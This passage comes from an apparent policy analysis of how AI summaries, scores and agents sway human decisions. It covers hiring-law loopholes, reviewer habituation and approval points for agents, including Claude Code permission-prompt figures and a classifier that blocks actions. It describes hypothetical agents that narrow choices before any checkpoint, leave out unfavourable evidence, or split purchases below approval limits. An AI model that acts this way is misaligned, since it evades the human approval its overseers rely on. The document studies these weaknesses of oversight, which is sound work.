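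The team also had some participants only read arguments. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the writing assistant had a stronger effect than these arguments. It says the researchers' explanation is that users in effect write the biased view themselves, and people tend to come to believe what they have written. This can't be the whole explanation if Particle.news is right that attitudes moved even among people who did not accept the suggestions. Seeing a suggestion while writing a sentence may be enough to shift the writer's attitude.

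The same explanation could apply to an official who edits a drafted refusal. Polishing the reasons could make them more convincing to the official, who might then judge the next similar claim more harshly too. This is speculation, partly because a benefit decision should depend on evidence that someone else can check, while an opinion about the death penalty rests largely on values. The researchers also made their assistants biased on purpose, and an ordinary drafting tool may have a weaker slant or none.

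Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning prevented the shift. Another study, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), found that people who already knew more about AI were slightly less affected by a biased model. The correlation was weak, and people who know about AI may differ in other ways. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias. These results give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much, though warning a volunteer once differs from training a professional.

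Helping readers check summaries looks more promising than warning them, judging by the small trial of medical summaries that linked to their sources. However, links can't show readers what a summary left out.

### Influence that helps

AI-written text can change a decision for the better. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which 49 health professionals evaluated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. The AI's replies scored higher for empathy and readability, and did not differ significantly in accuracy or relevance. A doctor who adopts the tone of such a draft has been influenced by it, to the patient's benefit.

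AI summaries can also improve decisions overall while harming some people. To use invented numbers, suppose officials without summaries wrongly refuse 12 of every 100 claims. With summaries, they get 10 of those 12 right because the software highlights evidence buried in the file, but they wrongly refuse 6 other people whose evidence it leaves out. Wrongful refusals fall from 12 to 8, and the tool has changed the result in 16 cases. The 6 people who would have succeeded without it most need a human to read their file.

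The same arithmetic applies when a study finds that quality stayed the same. In the Home Office's pilot, decisions were of similar quality with and without summaries. We can't tell from an average whether the summaries had no influence or corrected some decisions and spoiled roughly as many others.

### Professionals, and effects over months

The shifts in these experiments are well established for ordinary people over a few minutes. Large preregistered experiments found shifts from search summaries and writing assistants, and a smaller one found them from product summaries. None tested judges, lawyers, loan officers or benefits officials, and nearly all measured opinions or intentions instead of decisions with consequences.

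Professionals may be more resistant because they have training, may have to justify their decisions on appeal, and in many cases have learned to distrust summaries that make a complicated file look simple. But they usually have far more to read for each case than the volunteers had for each product, which makes it more tempting to rely on a summary, and they may see the same tool's output every day. The doctors who missed planted errors show that professional training isn't sufficient protection, but a simulation with twenty people can't show how large the problem is in practice.

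The New York study, the longest of those on drafts, lasted about ten months, but it measured how often staff used the drafts, not whether the drafts changed the advice patients received. Long experiments are possible. Lee's *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a nine-month experiment on an Asian car-selling platform, where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. It compared different versions and labels of review summaries with a control group that saw no summary. A bank or benefits office could vary its own summaries in a similar way if it protected the people whose cases were included.

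Over months of use, the effects might weaken if officials learn which documents a tool tends to miss and look for them, or strengthen if hundreds of accurate summaries persuade them that looking is a waste of time. A ten-minute experiment can't show which will happen.

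## How tools move outside a trigger over time

A tool's influence can change over months of use, but its legal classification usually stays as it was on the first day. This drift can begin in four ways. An organisation can describe or configure a tool so that an exemption covers it. Its staff can begin to use the tool for more than they did at first, for instance by no longer opening the source record. Reviewers who still open the record can check it less carefully. A supplier's update can turn a clerical tool into one that gives advice. Regulators and researchers have documented the conditions for the first two fairly well, but the evidence for the other two is mostly indirect.

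### Choosing a classification

A simple model shows when an exemption is worth claiming. Suppose a rule requires a human review that costs *c* dollars in each of *n* cases. An organisation avoids that cost if it classifies its tool as exempt, but with probability *p* a regulator later reclassifies the tool and imposes a penalty *F*. If the organisation cares only about money, claiming the exemption pays when

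*cn* > *pF*

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 reviews at $20 each cost $200,000. A 5% chance of reclassification and a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $50,000, so claiming the exemption saves $150,000 on average. To remove the incentive, the regulator would have to raise the chance of reclassification to 20% or the penalty to $4 million.

The model leaves out several factors. Reviews catch mistakes that might otherwise cost the organisation customers or lawsuits, so skipping them saves less than it seems to. A company that loses its exemption may also suffer bad publicity. But a regulator may find a violation and impose no penalty, for instance if the company corrects it within Colorado's sixty-day period. The model also treats classification as a bet on not getting caught, but many of these rules are unclear enough that a careful lawyer could honestly conclude a tool is exempt.

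The incentive to misclassify a tool also depends on how many reviews a rule requires. Colorado requires one only when a person asks for it after an adverse outcome. If a bank refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants and 5% of those refused ask for a review, 150 reviews at $20 each would cost it $3,000. That is far below the expected penalty of $50,000, so the bank has little financial reason to misclassify. The incentive is strongest under rules that require a review of every case.

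### How New York City narrowed its hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a partial test of the model. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law doesn't require human review, but it has an influence threshold like those in the rules that do. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

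The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to explain that phrase. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the threshold only if the employer relies solely on its "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human's conclusion. The department's first proposal had also covered outputs that an employer used to "modify" a conclusion, but its revised proposal of December 2022 dropped that word. The department said it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus".

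Suppose a department store in Manhattan rates applicants by a software score, their work history and an interview. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the law applies. If the store changes the weights to 33% each for the score and work history and 34% for the interview, the law no longer applies, although few hiring decisions would change. The store would still need an audit if it used the score alone to choose whom to interview, because the rule counts early screening as a decision. A tool that summarised each CV without rating or categorising the applicant would probably fall outside the rule, because the rule requires a simplified output to be a prediction or a classification.

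The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the definition appears to let employers use a tool without an audit outside those three situations. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

### The search for published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

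These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer may publish no audit because it uses no such tool, or because it has decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls below the threshold. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Little had changed a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for public audits up to November 2024 and found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

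Some of the missing audits probably reflect avoidance. Ben Fichter, whose firm has audited tools for a few dozen suppliers, said many employers think the law doesn't apply to them because their tool doesn't entirely replace human decision-making (NYSSCPA, *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short*, 2024, relaying a Wall Street Journal report). They misread the law, which also covers tools that substantially assist a human. One employer in the student search published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

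Employers also seem to have been selective about which audits they published. An audit reports impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If 48% of men and 36% of women get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 can draw an investigation. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

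Complying therefore exposes an employer with a bad result to more than the price of the audit, because the published figures could help someone sue. The penalty for not publishing is modest by comparison, at up to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer puts the chance of paying that maximum at 1%, the expected penalty is $5,475.

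There are also innocent explanations. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools in New York even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, as the industry was then new, or may have sent notices by email, which the students would not have received because they didn't apply for the jobs. Some documents were hard to find, and the follow-up letters turned up two audits that the students had missed. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. An employer might also have given a score less weight because of the law, which the city should arguably welcome.

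### Enforcement that never reached the silent employers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, up to June of that year and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that on one call the auditor was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

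The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. All 32 had published an audit, so both reviews measured how well employers complied once they had accepted that the law applied to them. Neither could show whether employers that published nothing had classified their tools correctly. Unless somebody complained, an employer that published nothing ran hardly any risk of inspection, less than one that published a flawed audit.

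The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence means little, because a law that lets employers judge their own coverage will produce little evidence of non-compliance even when non-compliance is common. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

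The odds may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

New York's experience is consistent with the cost model. Employers had wide discretion, something to lose by publishing and little reason to expect an inspection, and few published. But this does not confirm the model, because the number of employers that knew they were using a covered tool is unknown.

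### Support tools that reject people

The ICO spoke to more than 30 British employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published its findings in *Recruitment rewired* in March 2026. Most believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice they were using them to make solely automated decisions.

The ICO's chapter on *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see each candidate's answers and is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager makes the decision about the green candidates but only confirms the software's decision about the red ones. A single hiring round can therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, and the red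 candidates, who are rejected, are on the unprotected side.

High application volumes push managers in this direction. In one ICO example, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts. Spending three minutes on each would take 500 hours, while reading only the 500 that the software ranks highest would take 25. Nearly all the time saved comes from not reading the applications that the software ranks low. The ICO describes a tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement, which it saw most clearly when employers rejected candidates.

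The findings also suggest that organisations use tools for more than their makers intended. In a 2024 audit of developers, the ICO had noted that many designed and marketed their scores to support decisions rather than make them. Its work with employers suggests that the scores now make decisions. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-check company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. This matters for any law that classifies a tool by its maker's stated purpose, as the EU's AI Act does.

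The employers thought they were not making automated decisions, so they had not put in place the safeguards that UK law requires for such decisions. Candidates generally knew they were dealing with software, since they had to play its games or answer its questions, but the privacy notices rarely explained what the software did with the results. Many employers did have an ordinary procedure for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on.

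The employers took part voluntarily, so they may have been more confident about their practices than most. The ICO's *Key findings* present the work as a snapshot, and the work did not examine what happened to candidates. It therefore shows that a tool's official description and its real use can differ widely, but not how they came to differ. The managers may have read every application in the first year and gradually stopped, or they may never have read the red ones at all. The same uncertainty applies to the loan officer in the mortgage example. Officers plausibly open fewer files each month, but showing this would take a count of opened files from the tool's first week onwards.

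### Reviewers who rarely find a mistake

A reviewer can also keep opening every file but gradually read it less carefully, and not necessarily out of laziness. Suppose an AI summary contains a serious error in 2% of cases, and comparing a summary with the file takes ten minutes. Finding one error then takes over eight hours on average. If a better version of the tool cuts the rate to 0.5%, it takes over 33 hours. The reviewer's experience suggests that the checks are hardly worth making.

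A more accurate tool can let more errors through if reviewers come to trust it and check its advice less carefully. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives bad advice in 500 of 10,000 cases and attentive reviewers catch 90% of it, leaving 50 bad decisions. An improved version gives bad advice in only 100 cases, but the reviewers now catch just 40% of it, leaving 60. If their attention had fallen less, the improved version could have led to fewer bad decisions than the original. A test of the software alone would show the 80% drop in its error rate but not the increase in bad decisions.

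The evidence for habituation is weaker than people's confidence in it suggests. None of the studies of AI-drafted replies to patients measured whether clinicians checked the drafts less carefully over time. The reported 1.2 seconds per refusal at Cigna is a single average, with no earlier figure to compare it with.

The Home Office's asylum tool offers a more suggestive comparison. Specialists failed 22% of the summaries they sampled, while caseworkers reported only seven problems. Many caseworkers may have noticed faults without reporting them, especially if they were reading the whole transcript anyway. Still, an organisation that took the small number of reports as a sign of quality would have been badly misled. The comparison also doesn't show a trend, since caseworkers may have been as unlikely to report a fault in the first week as in the last.

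Override rates, which measure how often reviewers reject a tool's advice, have a similar weakness. Suppose loan officers overturn 10% of a tool's recommendations in January and 2% in December. The tool may have improved, the applicants may have changed, the officers may have learned that their early objections were mostly wrong, or they may have stopped checking. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many recommendations were wrong in each month. If independent readers found that 10% were wrong in January and 2% in December, the officers may be doing their job well. If 10% were still wrong in December, the officers are now accepting at least four fifths of the bad recommendations.

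Habituation is plausible given the results of short experiments and studies of a single point in time. To establish it, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months, with a known number of errors in their files.

### New software under an old classification

An update can increase a tool's influence even if the people using it change nothing. Suppose the Manhattan store has software that files applications by job and location, which is clerical work. The supplier then replaces the AI model, and each application now arrives with a comment such as "strong sales background, may not stay long". The store's register of AI tools still lists the software as a filing system, because the store never decided to use it to assess applicants and so had no reason to reconsider the entry.

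Periodic checks catch changes to a tool late. New York forbids an employer to use a covered tool if its last bias audit is more than a year old. If the supplier replaces the model two months after an audit, the employer could argue that the audit remains valid for ten more months. A regulator might answer that a new model makes it a new tool, and the rule's definitions don't settle the question.

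The next audit might not expose the problem either, because the rule normally requires auditors to use historical data. Suppose that men and women apply in equal numbers all year and that half of them apply before the update. The software selects 50% of the men throughout, but 45% of the women before the update and only 37% after it. Over the whole year it selects 41% of the women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82. That is just above the rule-of-thumb threshold, although the ratio for the new model alone is 0.74, which is below it.

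Some supervisors have anticipated such changes. Under the American guidance on model risk, banks should watch for conditions that could make an immaterial model material, though the guidance excludes generative AI. Neither the ICO nor Wright and colleagues compared successive versions of a tool, so they offer no direct evidence of how often an update moves a tool across a threshold. The risk is an inference from how suppliers deliver software and is, for now, the least documented of the four.

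### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Drift strengthens an older criticism of rules that rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argued that many policies let governments use algorithms only if a person keeps some control over the final decision. Legislators assumed that this would protect the public, but nobody had thoroughly examined whether it did. Green reasoned that if people can't oversee algorithms as the policies intend, the policies relieve flawed algorithms of scrutiny without fixing them, and the human reviewer gives them legitimacy.

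On this view, drift makes the problem worse over time. An agency may introduce a tool and gain approval for it because the reviewers are careful. If they later stop checking, the approval remains.

One reply is that Green's conclusion is conditional, and the evidence on whether the condition holds is mixed. Many doctors missed planted errors in drafts, but people who read one-sided product summaries corrected themselves after seeing the original reviews. Human oversight may fail mainly where reviewers lack the source record or the time to read it, and employers can provide both, at a cost.

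A stronger reply is that courts and regulators can enforce a requirement of human involvement, as in the Uber case. The ICO could tell employers either to consider every candidate properly or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions, because the test in UK law is whether human involvement is meaningful. Without the requirement, a manager who glanced at the red candidates would have raised no legal question. But the requirement helps only when somebody investigates.

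It therefore matters whether human oversight adds to testing of the tool or replaces it. Local Law 144's main safeguard is an audit of the software rather than a human reviewer, so Green's criticism should not apply to it. But under the city's rule, an employer does not need the audit if its staff give another factor slightly more weight than the tool's output. In that case, human involvement removes the one test that might have revealed a biased tool. Wright and colleagues would close this gap by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers could then no longer avoid the audit by adjusting weights, though a tool that describes applicants in prose would still be outside the law.

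## AI agents and approval before an action

Rules for AI agents depend on what the software is about to do, so they mostly avoid disputes about how much weight an employer gives a score. An agent can usually search, read and write freely. Before it does something irreversible, costly or outside its permissions, it must stop at an approval point and wait for a human to let it continue.

A trigger that requires approval before an action is easier to apply than an influence threshold, but an agent can settle most of a decision through cheap, reversible and permitted steps that never require approval.

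### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026 Singapore's government launched IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is a government body, and the framework advises organisations without binding them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. Organisations should decide which steps need human approval, and the framework suggests four conditions:

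| What sets off approval | Examples in the framework |
|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in fields such as health care or law; actions that may create liability |
| Irreversibility | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments |
| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median |
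| A limit set by the user | Purchases above a certain amount |

The first row covers only "final" decisions, so a hospital's agent could rule out five of six treatments without approval, as long as a doctor makes the final decision.

IMDA kept these conditions in a revised version in May and added examples from companies. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can by default read files without approval but needs permission to change them, run commands or contact other computers. This is sensible for programming, since reading a file doesn't alter it. But when an agent informs a decision, much of its influence comes from what it reads and passes on. In the mortgage example, an agent could read the payslips and skip the letter about missed payments without needing approval for either.

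One approval can also cover many later actions. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for a session, and permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. The program prompts the user again if a later command looks suspicious.

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, and not to give people long logs or raw data. The May version adds that a request should include useful details such as the action's risk or a confidence score. This is good advice, because few people would read a thousand-line log before approving a payment. But a short request is a summary, and the agent or related software will usually write it, so the approver is in much the same position as the loan officer with a one-page summary. The framework also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so a convincing reason in the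 request doesn't prove that the agent acted on it.

### SAFR and its four outcomes

*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) describes in more detail how an agent's proposal reaches a human. MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, published this white paper on 3 July 2026. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

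Every action within SAFR's scope passes a checkpoint before it happens. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains the process. A "governance envelope" records what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. Software confirms that the agent is on the institution's register and then retrieves the rules that apply, such as company policies, regulations and the customer's instructions. A component called the disposition engine checks the proposal against these rules and chooses one of four outcomes:

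- *Deny* stops the action.
- *Escalate* pauses it until a human decides.
- *Auto-execute* lets it go ahead.
- *Observe* lets it go ahead but flags it for monitoring.

A human therefore decides on an action in advance only if the engine escalates it. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that affect the engine's decision: whether the action is reversible, how much money it involves, how severely it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is new or anomalous. Each institution sets its own rules and risk thresholds. At a hypothetical bank, the engine might let an agent pay a regular supplier's $2,000 invoice, escalate an $80,000 payment to a new account, and deny a payment outside the agent's mandate.

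The commentator Tarry Singh observes that SAFR doesn't include a "human in the loop" as a general fallback. The white paper's reason, as quoted by the software company Akka, is that the volume and speed of agents' decisions make human oversight of each action "operationally impossible".

SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. But MAS's guidelines on AI risk also cover agents, so a bank that ignores SAFR will still have to manage the risks of its AI agents.

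According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that can act on their own, not those that only produce recommendations for people to review. The boundary is less strict in practice. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists uses in which agents assess documents for compliance staff or draft material for clients. An institution can evidently put written output through the checkpoint, but SAFR's stated purpose gives it little reason to do so when a human will make the decision.

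Even when the engine escalates a case, the human may not see everything that matters. Suppose an agent proposes to refuse the mortgage and the engine escalates the refusal because of its effect on the customer. The envelope contains the evidence that supports refusing, such as the two missed payments. The letter explaining those payments does not support refusal, so the envelope could be complete without it. SAFR provides some protection because, as Boksic explains, its controls include checking the quality of the evidence, and the envelope also records the agent's tool calls and the data it retrieved. A reviewer who studied that record might notice that the agent never opened the letter, but IMDA wants to spare reviewers from reading such detailed logs.

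### Twelve suppliers, three finalists

A school district needs a catering company, and twelve companies submit bids. An AI agent reads the bids, drops nine and writes a two-page memo about the other three. A manager reads the memo, chooses one company and approves the contract, which the agent then sends.

The approval point has worked as intended, because a human approved a costly commitment before the agent made it. But the agent had already done more than half of the selecting. Information theory measures a selection in bits, where one bit halves the number of options. Going from twelve companies to six and then to three takes two halvings:

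- The agent supplied log₂(12/3) = 2 bits.
- The manager supplied log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits.

The whole choice took about 3.58 bits, so 56% of the selection came before the approval point.

This figure assumes that all twelve companies were equally likely to win at the start, and that the three finalists were equally likely once the agent had chosen them. It also assumes that the manager didn't bring back any of the nine companies the agent dropped, and that the agent decided for itself how to narrow the field. If the manager had told it to drop every company without a food safety certificate, and that rule removed six, one of the agent's two bits should be credited to the manager.

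Relaxing the first assumption changes the result a great deal. Suppose everyone knew that three large companies each had a 30% chance of being chosen and the other nine shared the remaining 10% equally. An agent that kept the three favourites would supply only log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, or about 9% of the selection, because the manager would probably have chosen one of them anyway. An agent that kept three of the outsiders would supply about 4.9 bits, or 76%. Measuring the agent's influence therefore requires an estimate of which companies the manager would have favoured, as well as a count of those the agent dropped.

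Bits also measure only how far a choice was narrowed, not how much was at stake. The agent's 56% would matter little to the children who eat the meals if the twelve companies were nearly identical, but it would matter a lot if one of the nine the agent excluded was the only company that could cater safely for severe allergies.

The calculation has so far ignored that the agent also wrote the memo. Suppose the memo's wording raised one finalist's chance of being chosen from a third to 80%, and the manager chose that company. The manager then supplied only log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits, and the agent's share rises to 91%. This also assumes that the memo's wording, not the company's merits, moved the manager. If any fair description would have favoured the same company, the increase should be credited to the company's bid.

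### Why the triggers miss the shortlist

IMDA's framework lists "biased vendor selection in procurement" as a risk of using agents. Its suggested conditions for human approval would cover the contract, which creates liability, but probably not the shortlist. Cutting twelve bids to three doesn't delete data or spend money, and it isn't unusual behaviour for an agent doing procurement. Managers could set their own limit on shortlisting, but they would have to think of it themselves.

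SAFR would have a similar difficulty if a bank used the agent to choose a caterer. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR can be installed so that the agent produces a governance record before each proposed action, or so that a gateway intercepts the requests the agent sends to other systems. The gateway wouldn't detect a dropped bid, because the agent sends no request when it drops a bid it has already loaded. The governance record could cover the shortlist only if the bank had defined shortlisting as an action. The European Commission's approach of assessing an agent's linked steps together would fit this case better, but the AI Act doesn't list choosing a caterer as a high-risk use.

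Checking actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If purchases above $10,000 need approval, an agent could order $36,000 of kitchen equipment in four lots of $9,000 without needing approval for any of them. It might not be trying to evade the limit, since four different suppliers might have offered the best prices. A limit on total spending would catch this, and SAFR's controls include limits on exposure, but a shortlist has no equivalent running total.

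X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, has human checkpoints when its agents shortlist candidates as well as at the final selection. Recruiters see scores and the reasons for the ranking, and can override them. With a similar checkpoint in the catering example, the manager would have to approve dropping the nine companies before the agent wrote about the other three. This would help if the manager opened some of the rejected bids, but much less if they saw only a list of nine names with a sentence of criticism beside each. In recruitment there may be thousands of names, and a recruiter has little time to consider each one.

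### How often people say no

The best figures on how people use approval points come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to show a permission prompt by default before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic has an interest in these figures because customers get more use out of an agent that runs without interruption. The figures also mostly concern programmers, whose mistakes are often easier to detect than a bad shortlist.

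Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts; Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. But a low rate may also mean that few of the proposed actions were bad.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

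That decline is direct evidence of habituation, though only within one session, not over months of work. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Even if the actual rate were several times higher, many dangerous commands would still get through.

People pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows users choices they can judge before the agent makes them. In the catering example, a manager might object to a plan to "drop any company with fewer than fifty staff", but approve the contract without knowing that the agent had applied this rule. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because plans may be wrong more often than commands,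 and a user may reject a good plan in order to refine it.

Many users also turn off the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips checks. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, write that people using Cursor, another coding tool, stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

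Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from the same study that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Carelessness may explain part of the increase, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Anthropic's study adds that the default settings required approval for every action, so some users may have been changing settings that never suited them.

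### Letting software approve

Anthropic responded by having software review most actions. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a separate automated check, called a classifier, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

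The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had missed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users choose the mode and may prefer manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

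For dangerous commands, automated approval may well be safer than approval by a tired programmer. But the classifier checks for much the same things as the human approval points, so auto mode enforces an action trigger better without extending it to indirect influence. The classifier could stop an agent from publishing the twelve confidential bids on a public website, but writing a lopsided memo about three of them would involve nothing it checks for.

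### More choices behind each approval

More capable agents can take on longer tasks, so a single approval can cover more choices. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by its "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR summarised the trend in the title of a later report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

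Suppose an agent makes one choice worth questioning, such as which source to trust or which option to drop, for every ten minutes the task would take a person. A one-hour task then contains 6 of these choices, and a twenty-hour task contains 120. A person who approves only the result approves all of them at once. If there is an independent 1% chance that the person would have rejected each choice, the chance of at least one bad choice is about 6% in the short task and 70% in the long one. To keep the risk at 6% in the long task, the agent would have to make bad choices about one-twentieth as often.

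These invented rates only illustrate the direction of the effect. A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs or how long people let it run. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that users gave models less freedom than the models could handle. Organisations can also add approval points partway through a long task, though each extra prompt brings back the fatigue the testers showed.

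The person approving the result also depends on the agent's account of those 120 choices, and explaining choices is a separate skill from making them. The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models still struggled to pick out key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

Both weaknesses could affect a memo that an agent writes for an approver. The agent could read all twelve bids accurately and still bury the fact that one finalist lost a contract last year over hygiene. If the manager then asked it to compare its shortlist with a colleague's better one, it might favour its own.

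### Whether better agents inform people better

More capable agents could plausibly make approval more meaningful. A manager with twelve bids of eighty pages each would probably skim most of them, whereas an agent can read all 960 pages, check the references and notice that two prices leave out delivery. It can also explain things the manager wouldn't otherwise understand. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, for example, it describes in plain language what the command does, including any side effects. An agent can also ask for help before it makes a choice. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that, in Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it.

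Agents also compare better with human staff than the catering example suggests. Human assistants who draw up shortlists get tired and have favourite suppliers. An agent that keeps a full record of its searches may be easier to check than an assistant who threw away nine bids. If the agent also gets better at recognising what matters, it could still account for 56% of the selection but make a better choice and explain it better.

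This argument is strongest where the approver can easily check the explanation, as when a programmer can run the code or a manager can look up a price. It is weaker for omissions, because a clearer memo about three companies still leaves out the other nine unless someone asks for them. IMDA also warns that automation bias is a bigger concern with more capable agents, since people tend to trust a system that has performed well before. For example, a manager who has received forty excellent memos is less likely to open the bids behind the next one.

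Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle whether better explanations outweigh this extra trust, because its testers judged single commands rather than an agent's account of a long task. To test this directly, researchers could give managers memos from an older and a newer agent, leave the same important fact out of both, and count how many managers went back to the bids.

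## Measuring influence and writing better triggers

An experiment that gave managers memos with a fact missing would measure the memos' counterfactual influence, or how far they changed the managers' decisions. Nobody can observe this influence in a single case, because a loan officer who has read a summary can't go back and decide the same application without having read it. An organisation can estimate it across many cases, but the estimates are rougher than most people would expect, which matters for anyone writing a trigger based on influence.

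### Three measures of influence

The flip rate is the share of cases whose outcome changes because of the AI's output. Suppose an official decides 100 benefit claims with the help of AI summaries. Without the summaries, the official would have approved 8 of the claims they refused and refused 3 of the claims they approved. The flip rate is 11%.

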